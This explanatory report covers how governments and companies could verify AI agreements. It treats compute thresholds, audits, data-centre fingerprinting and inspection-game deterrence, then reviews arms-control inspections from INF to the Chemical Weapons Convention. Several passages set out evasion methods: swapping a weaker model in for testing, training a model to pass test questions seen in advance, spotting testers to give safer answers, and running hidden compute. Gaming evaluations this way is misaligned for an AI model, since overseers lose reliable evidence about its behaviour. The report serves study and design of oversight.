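# Cooperation on AI risk between governments and companies that do not trust one another: verification and cross-border auditing

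## What does it mean to cooperate on AI without trust?

Governments and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) share some of its dangers. A model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon can cause deaths far from the country whose company released it, and so can a system that its developers can no longer control. Limits on such models could benefit everyone, but each party has reason to doubt that its rivals would keep them. Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it keeps an agreed rule.

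Verification is best known from arms control. In a report to the United Nations (2007), government experts from sixteen countries, including the United States, Russia and China, defined it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party meets its obligations. They also acknowledged that some breaches may escape detection, for instance when goods have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are such goods, because the same hardware can serve a customer-service chatbot or a weapons laboratory.

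Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why a careful state may be unwilling to go first. If carelessly built AI systems made it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, a state that alone took care would still face the danger from everyone else's systems, and would have weakened its own AI industry for little gain. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare such deadlocks to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot rely on each other both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A credible way to check that others are complying can make cooperation possible.

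### Who distrusts whom, and why

The inspecting party checks the conduct of the inspected party (technical papers call them the "verifier" and the "prover"). In an agreement between two states, such as the United States and China, each may have to play both roles. A treaty between governments also affects private firms, because each government would have to make the companies on its territory comply.

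Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that states worry a rival will find and exploit weak points in their industrial or military systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, adds that joint safety work may advance dangerous capabilities for everybody or help the side that is behind to catch up. Verification carries its own risks, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees the security systems around them, and a rival who helps design the checking equipment could hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues still judge verification research to be one of the easier areas for rivals to work on together, partly because the parties can confine a check to narrow claims.

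In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) assume that competing governments will not give each other deep access for direct inspection, and they propose independent auditors as go-betweens. They call this assumption conservative because rivals have inspected each other's missile sites in the past.

AI companies fear that competitors will learn the core insights behind their commercial advantage. They may still want a common rule because, as Harack points out, an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island could endanger firms that had no part in it. But a company that secretly skips costly precautions gains an advantage over those that take them, so an industry-wide rule needs evidence that everyone follows it.

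The relation between a state and a foreign company is more lopsided. The state can often close its market to the company's product, while the company holds the model and most of the knowledge about it. The state also has secrets to protect when it inspects the model. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the American developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated one way to protect both sides' secrets. Both sides inspected a piece of code, then ran it on data that neither revealed to the other. Harack thinks the method is ready for commercial models, but he would not count on the underlying chip security to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

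### Models, chips and compute

Training produces an AI model. Chips run an enormous set of examples through a network of adjustable numbers, and the training program repeatedly changes those numbers to reduce the model's errors. The final numbers are called the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Training a leading model takes weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, continues for as long as the model has users.

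Both need AI chips, processors specialised for doing many calculations in parallel. Engineers call the amount of calculation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was for the model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known AI data centre, owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

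An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a site of that size could repeat the Grok 4 training run in a little over eight days at full speed, or in three to four weeks at the efficiency that training usually reaches. Inspectors would therefore have to watch closely, because a month's gap in one building's records could hide a training run as large as any on public record.

Most schemes for checking AI start from the chips because chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues argue that this makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Baker and colleagues add that electricity has too many other uses to be counted instead. An agreement must then set a threshold for how much compute matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the options of a threshold on total compute, which limits the amount of work, or on operations per second,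 which limits the size of the machine. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes small firms and home computers.

### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit is broader. An independent party uses non-public information to assess a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. The auditor might run evaluations, interview staff and read records of how the company allocates its chips. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and reserve the term "treaty-grade verification" for checks that hold up even if the inspected party takes every opportunity to deceive.

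Verification means checking whether the facts match a given claim or rule. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish it from open-ended assessment, such as finding out what data a model was trained on. Confirming or refuting a developer's statement that the model was trained on one particular dataset would be verification.

The distinction matters because a sound evaluation can leave compliance with a rule almost entirely unchecked. Anyone can ask a company's public chatbot about pathogens, but as Baker and colleagues note, that would not reveal models the company uses privately. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester's questions or internet address and give safer answers. Nor would the answers show how the developer had trained the model.

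### From a rule to a response

A workable scheme needs a rule, a declaration by the inspected party, a check of that declaration, and a response to what the check finds. Baker and colleagues offer a rule that makes a good running example. Every future frontier model (roughly, one close to the best in the world) must undergo specific tests of how much it would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it and show by further tests that it has done so before deploying the model on a large scale.

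Suppose two rival states adopt this rule, and a developer in one of them has just finished a model. The declaration has two parts. Owners of large computing clusters report what they have and where it is. The organisations that use those clusters report the data and code that went into their computations, the weights that came out, and later the material from the model's use. The second part is far more sensitive because it contains the developer's most valuable property. Baker and colleagues therefore want the developer to report it through technology that lets the inspecting party run tests on the material without being able to read or copy it.

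The response to a check depends on its outcome. If a model does badly on a test, the developer has to work on it further. A false declaration is more serious between the two states and may lead to closer inspection or sanctions. If the developer refuses the check, the inspecting party can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Checking and punishment can be left to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, looks for breaches of nuclear rules and mainly leaves enforcement to states. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise separates the technical means of checking from the institution that settles disputes and imposes penalties.

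### Four tasks for the inspecting party

Checking compliance is the hard part. Baker and colleagues divide it into four tasks, based on the ways a party could cheat. A party could lie about a declared activity, truthfully declare an activity that breaks the agreement and hope nobody notices, use a known data centre for undeclared work, or keep a secret data centre.

The first task is to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed. In the weapons-test example, the developer might hand over a weaker model for testing and release a stronger one under the same name. The inspecting party must confirm that the declared data and code produced the declared weights, and that the answers users receive come from those weights. It must also check any claim that some of the chips were doing work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation.

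Next, the inspecting party has to confirm that the declared model has the properties the rule requires. The weapons test is part of this step. A developer may declare everything honestly and still break the rule, for example by releasing the model without the necessary approval or by training it on data that included prohibited biological sequences.

Inspectors also need to account for all large-scale use of the data centres that the inspected party has declared, because the developer might train one model for the inspectors and a second one on the same chips at night. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data traffic into and out of a data centre as time-stamped hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the contents. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This record is only raw evidence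 of what the chips did, so inspectors still need separate checks of whether the declared results are correct and whether the model passes its test.

Finally, the inspecting party must rule out hidden computing, such as secret buildings, undeclared clusters inside known data centres, and large numbers of chips spread across many small sites.

If all four checks succeed, the inspected party has made no large-scale use of AI chips in breach of the rule. In practice each check can fail, and a rational cheat will target the weakest. If an inspecting party would catch a violation with 90 per cent probability at three of the checks but only 20 per cent at the search for hidden data centres, the scheme as a whole has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation. More spending on the other three would hardly help. Baker and colleagues admit that this is a rule of thumb. A secret data centre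 costs much more than a false log entry, which may push a cheat towards a riskier but cheaper method.

A party could also cheat by splitting a violation into parts that are each below the limit. Someone who does 60 per cent of a forbidden amount of computing in a declared data centre and 60 per cent in a hidden one exceeds the limit overall but not in either place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party look for anything above half the limit in each place, so that it would notice both.

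Not every relationship calls for all four tasks. A foreign company that only wants to show a government that one product passed the weapons test can do so by proving where the model came from and how it scored. Two rival states need more, because each wants to know that the other has no untested model in use elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that nobody has left out anything important. It is a major reason agreements between states are much more demanding than product checks. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could change this.

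### When the rule itself misses its aim

All of this shows at most that a party kept the rule as written. Baker and colleagues stress that even a perfectly verified technical rule ("the model scores below Y on this test") may not prevent what policymakers wanted to prevent, and the weapons test shows how easily that can happen.

Tests of biological knowledge are mostly written exercises. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight of them to measure how much AI helps beginners. In five, including the Virology Capabilities Test, participants pick the right answers from a list. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work instead in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.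 About half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, which already beat experts on written biology tests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

A rule based on written scores might therefore have held back models that gave beginners little practical help. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and participants with AI got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They studied only beginners, using models that are now well over a year old. A limit drawn from their figures could just as well be too lax for the models of late 2026, or for a trained biologist.

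A rule about thousands of chips also fails to cover someone who runs a copied frontier model on a handful of them. Baker and colleagues concede that such a model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. They recommend that policymakers who cannot target the harm precisely set cautious thresholds and revise them regularly as understanding improves.

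## Why do rivals resist inspection even when both would gain from a limit?

Two rival states may fail to agree on inspections even when each would be better off if both kept to a limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that each side's expectation that the other will cheat does not fully explain this. A state that wants to prove its honesty could let in as many inspectors as its rival asks for, which would expose any cheating at once, yet states seldom do so.

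### How likely must detection be?

A simple game shows how much inspection an agreement needs. Two states, A and B, each either keep the limit or secretly break it. The made-up scores below, with A's first, measure how much better or worse off each state is than in an open race.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 12, 12 | −4, 16 |
| **A cheats** | 16, −4 | 0, 0 |

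Without inspection, the states are again in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whether the other complies (16 instead of 12) or cheats (0 instead of −4). Both therefore cheat and get 0, when they could each have had 12 by complying.

Now let inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other state to respond by going back to racing. A state that cheats undetected gains g = 4 over honest compliance. A state caught cheating loses L = 12, because it is back at 0. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pL, so compliance pays when

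p > g / (g + L) = 4 / 16 = 25 per cent.

Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them. But even the weakest check must have at least a 25 per cent chance of detecting a violation, so the 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre in the earlier example would be too low.

The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If a secret project promised a gain of 36 instead of 4, inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance of catching it. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they reduce the reward for honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 per cent of the time, and the agreement then collapses, the threshold rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

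Mathematicians have studied "inspection games", which model an inspector and a party that may cheat, since the early 1960s. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) recounts that Dresher and Kuhn developed them at that time with American-Soviet arms control in mind. One difficulty is that inspections cost money. An inspector who never finds anything is tempted to stop inspecting, and once the other side expects that, cheating becomes worthwhile again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes how an inspector who can commit in advance to a randomised schedule can deter cheating for as long as inspections remain.

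Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI between two countries, one six months behind the other. Gan's scores, which are also illustrative, give g = 0.7 and L = 1.5, and so a threshold of about 32 per cent. Finding a violation helps only if it happens before the cheat overtakes its rival, which would take the follower 12 months at the start of the pause. A monitoring system that took 31 months on average to find a violation would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within those 12 months, just enough to meet the threshold.

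Monitoring at the threshold would also let 68 per cent of actual attempts succeed. It deters a government that makes the same calculation and reaches the same result, but offers little protection against one that is reckless or that values success more highly than its rival supposes. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, by Gan's formula.

The deadline also gets shorter during a pause, because countries keep installing chips and a secret project that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the 12 months shrink to less than six by the end of the second year, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles. After about 19 months, the burden of that monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to either side. The problem is worse when rivals are closer together. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing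 power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and the burden of enough monitoring would then outweigh the agreement's value from the first day. The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. The trends seem more robust, and they would make a pause between the United States and China harder to sustain if the two are near equals.

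### What inspection gives away

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman focus on the information that inspections leak, and treat inspectors' budgets as negligible next to the cost of an arms race.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm and its rival monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but so little that the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other (the security requirement). If the inspected state expects its rival to exploit what the inspectors see, it will refuse them, even if it has nothing to hide.

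Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors before the 2003 Iraq war because inspections threatened his personal security. The office that had concealed his weapons programmes also ran his security, so inspectors could not examine one without learning about the other. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials read his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

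In the worked example, suppose that each ten-percentage-point increase in the detection rate exposes secrets worth 3 to the inspected state, whether or not it cheats. The agreement is worth 12 to that state, so it will accept inspection that catches up to 40 per cent of violations. Deterrence requires only 25 per cent, so any rate between the two is both acceptable and enough to deter cheating. If the same inspections expose secrets worth twice as much, the state will accept a rate of at most 20 per cent. No level of inspection then meets both conditions, although both states would still prefer a limit to a race.

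| Case | g | L | Secrets exposed per ten points of detection | Least detection that deters | Most the inspected state accepts | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 40% | Yes |
| Inspection exposes more | 4 | 12 | 6 | 25% | 20% | No |
| Cheating pays more | 12 | 12 | 3 | 50% | 40% | No |
| Inspection exposes more, but both fear the race more | 4 | 16 | 6 | 20% | 27% | Yes |

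This simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the upper limit comes from the watching state's temptation to break the agreement. The temptation remains when both states inspect each other, because each learns the other's secrets, and that knowledge is what makes breaking the agreement attractive. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

They also conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible without perfect monitoring, however great the temptation to cheat. That is a strong reason to work on methods that expose less, such as devices that check a computation without showing its contents. The conclusion depends on monitoring being cheap, which Gan does not assume.

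The risk a state takes by letting inspectors into an AI facility depends a good deal on what else is in the building. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors who count chips also learn where the data centres are, which an army that relies on those chips will not want a rival to know. Inspecting a commercial site with no military customers carries much less risk. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, before anyone has agreed to inspections.

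Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the inspecting and report only whether the inspected state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. States can also monitor each other by satellite without permission, though this works better for counting buildings than for learning what the chips inside them compute.

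### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that two properties matter most for goods with both military and civilian uses, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to AI. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more inspectors will see that is unrelated to the agreement.

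Limits on a military technology are most likely to succeed when it is distinct from other technologies and easy to recognise. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but never aircraft, because a factory making commercial planes could soon switch to bombers.

General-purpose AI does badly on both counts, because military and civilian users often share models as well as chips, and more and more institutions use both. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls the military and civilian uses of AI "inseparable", a worse rating than it gives nuclear technology. It adds that commercial competition would drive AI development even if military competition stopped.

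This difficulty is greatest for a rule that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI. The weapons-test rule described earlier covers every frontier model, so inspectors do not have to find out what a model is for. They must still examine data centres that may serve an army and thousands of companies at once, so the problem of exposure remains. Harack and colleagues are likewise less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons than rules on data centres. Even after five years of serious work, they expect states to be able to verify the weapons rules only to a limited extent.

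Katzke and Futerman see another exception in superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites, and no economy would depend on the system before it existed. The point about economies is a good one, but the point about satellites is doubtful, because a company training its next commercial model uses the same sort of data centre and could reach superintelligence without announcing a project. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computation. Harack and colleagues think it prudent to plan for both possibilities.

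### Is a negotiated limit worth the risk?

The most common objection is that restraint hands the lead to a rival. Baker and colleagues report that this argument has already weakened regulation in the United States and China. Lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would give America's advantage to China, and Beijing retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. The objection is sound when only one side stops; in Gan's example, a leader that stops alone loses its whole lead within a year. When both sides stop, neither falls behind unless the other cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification keeps a cheater's head start small, because the other side can resume the race as soon as it finds out.

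Sceptics doubt that it would. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington, anxious to protect the arms control process, is typically slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the worked example, if a government acts on only half of the violations it detects, the detection rate needed for deterrence doubles to 50 per cent. If it acts on fewer than a quarter, even perfect inspection will not deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours cooperation, accepts that verification only supplies information and that enforcement is needed to deter cheating. The sceptics have therefore found a real weakness, but it lies in governments' resolve, which better inspection technology will not fix.

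Some people fear verification itself. Baker and colleagues warn that without restraint it could leak secrets, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. A device that can check what a chip is doing might also be able to switch it off, which would give whoever controlled such devices power over every company and country that used them. Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race concentrates power too, because the few people in charge of a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and in a race they would build it quickly and in secret. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers racing, but making an inspectorate safe still depends on the safeguards.

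The case for limits rests mainly on shared danger. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is so likely to end in war, loss of control or tyranny at home that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. They use a "trust dilemma" instead, in which each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0, so neither gains by racing while the other holds back. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above about 11 per cent, so even patchy verification could be enough.

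Restraint then depends on whether governments believe that winning the race is nearly as bad as losing it. Katzke and Futerman give an example of why they may not. A government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model of the race, the severity of the disaster does not affect the point at which a player deploys its system, because waiting does not make the disaster any less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace because the other side can retaliate. But the model describes a race in which neither side's restraint depends on the other's. A verified limit would let each side hold back on condition that the other did too, and waiting would then reduce the danger.

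The historical record is only modestly encouraging. Harack and colleagues set out a pessimistic reading in which states have never accepted significant restraint on an important military technology unless they had a substitute for it. The United States, for example, already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a shock can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly. Vaynman, in a later book, finds that during domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, some states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

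In the last row of the table, inspections expose as much as in the case where no agreement was possible, but both governments now think the race is a third worse than before. This change alone opens a narrow range, between 20 and 27 per cent detection, that both could accept.

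## What did arms control inspections achieve between adversaries?

Rival governments have several times agreed on how much inspection to accept. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles while the other side's inspectors watched.

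### The INF Treaty: watching the factory gate

Each side first declared where its missiles were. According to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), there were 31 such sites in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, and inspectors had 90 days to check the declared figures. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for another five, or 185 in all. Counting every kind of visit, Ambassador Steven Steiner gives totals of 540 American inspections and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). (The fact sheet has 851 and 540, apparently because someone mistook the combined total for the American share.)

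A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was the hardest place to check. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. But American inspectors inside the plant would have seen how the Soviet Union built some of its most modern weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes a compromise in which up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, watched its gates day and night and patrolled the fence, but had no right to go inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared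 scanner, and the Soviets used a pole with black and white stripes.

The second stage was 2.87 metres long in an SS-20 missile and 3.07 metres long in an SS-25. The Americans therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railway wagon, to measure the second stage through the missile's canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year to look at the missile inside. These checks let them determine whether a missile was an SS-20 while revealing little else about it.

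The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to aspects of the X-ray machine, including the way it stored images on magnetic tape, and did not accept that it was ready for use. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that a wagon carrying a missile waited under American observation for more than a week before the Soviets removed it unscanned. Two more wagons left without a scan the same day. The Americans were able to look inside the first canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the site and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement. Scanning was under way by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector, remembers the episode as a rare low point.

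Inspectors cannot see what left a site before they arrived. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved 72 SS-23 missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that Washington did not learn of the transfer until 1990, and an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990) traces the discovery to an East German news report. Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the signature and the three countries were not parties to the treaty, but Washington called this bad faith.

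The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. By the American account, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, within a few years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. American intelligence agencies found the breach without inspectors on the ground, but it took them years. Russia denied any violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

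### New START: counting warheads, then losing count

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that an earlier treaty had assigned a number of warheads to each type of launcher, which gave an upper limit but not an actual count. Under New START, inspectors needed to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built.

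Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at every missile and submarine base. It also notified the other side when a missile moved into or out of service, and each missile had its own identification number. Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight of other kinds. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number remained obvious.

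Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the hosts did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random choices would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one of them. If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. Such sampling therefore deters large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating.

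By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that none of this had publicly revealed a violation. Both sides had suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and when the United States announced a new one in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities the next day. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States began withholding its own.

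The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) suggests what inspections had contributed. Without them, the department was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. Satellites and other intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

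New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year without verification, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but apparently never replied. On the day the treaty expired, he asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear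 risks. That agreement is still far from a limit that could be inspected.

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. It suggests states could cooperate to make their launchers and bombers easier to count from space. An AI agreement that requires inspectors inside data centres would face the same political obstacle.

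### Nuclear safeguards and the Argentine-Brazilian agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium. A state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and measure it, put seals on containers, and compare what enters a plant with what leaves. If material is missing, the state has to explain where it went.

Accounts work badly for plants that nobody has declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and uses Iran as its example for the IAEA. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections afterwards confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. Accurate inspections did not preserve the deal.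 The IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied when the United States withdrew in 2018, partly because the Trump administration thought the limits too weak. Iran later reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

Argentina and Brazil had both developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA joined the arrangement through a four-party agreement and draws its own conclusions, so the two countries cannot simply agree to overlook each other's breaches.

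ABACC's inspectors also count nuclear material, and they make roughly a hundred visits a year. Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende posed much the same problem as Votkinsk. Brazil put panels around its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, to hide their design. Inspectors could measure the uranium going in and coming out but could not see the machines. The IAEA objected, and in 2004 it settled for a better view of the surrounding pipes and equipment.

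ABACC has not publicly reported that Brazil or Argentina diverted nuclear material to weapons. But the two governments had begun to reconcile before the agency existed, and their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants in the late 1980s. ABACC is therefore better evidence that mutual inspection can sustain a reconciliation than that it can start one.

### Chemical plants and the unused right of challenge

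The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a large civilian industry as well as military sites, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 inspections of commercial plants a year. They also watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a task that ended in 2023.

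The convention protects commercial secrets through "managed access", which lets a host limit what inspectors see without turning them away. Under its verification annex, hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the company's product. They may ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

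Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

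One likely reason is that a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself, invites a challenge in return, and may show its rival what its spies know. The deadlines are also looser than they look, because the annex gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. A state could hardly dismantle a chemical factory in four and a half days, but a data centre operator could delete its files in much less time, so challenge inspections of AI sites would need records that the operator cannot alter.

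The OPCW had less success in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Its investigators established this, and its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the United Nations Security Council.

### Why the biological weapons talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned the programme's extent from two scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

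Governments spent the 1990s trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts studied possible measures from 1991, and negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, and the talks collapsed.

The United States objected that inspections would find too little. Ambassador Donald Mahley said a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", since weapons work can be done in an ordinary laboratory that the protocol would not have covered. The United States also objected that visits could expose confidential business information, such as the strains and production methods that a drug company had spent years developing, and secrets of the American programme for defence against biological weapons.

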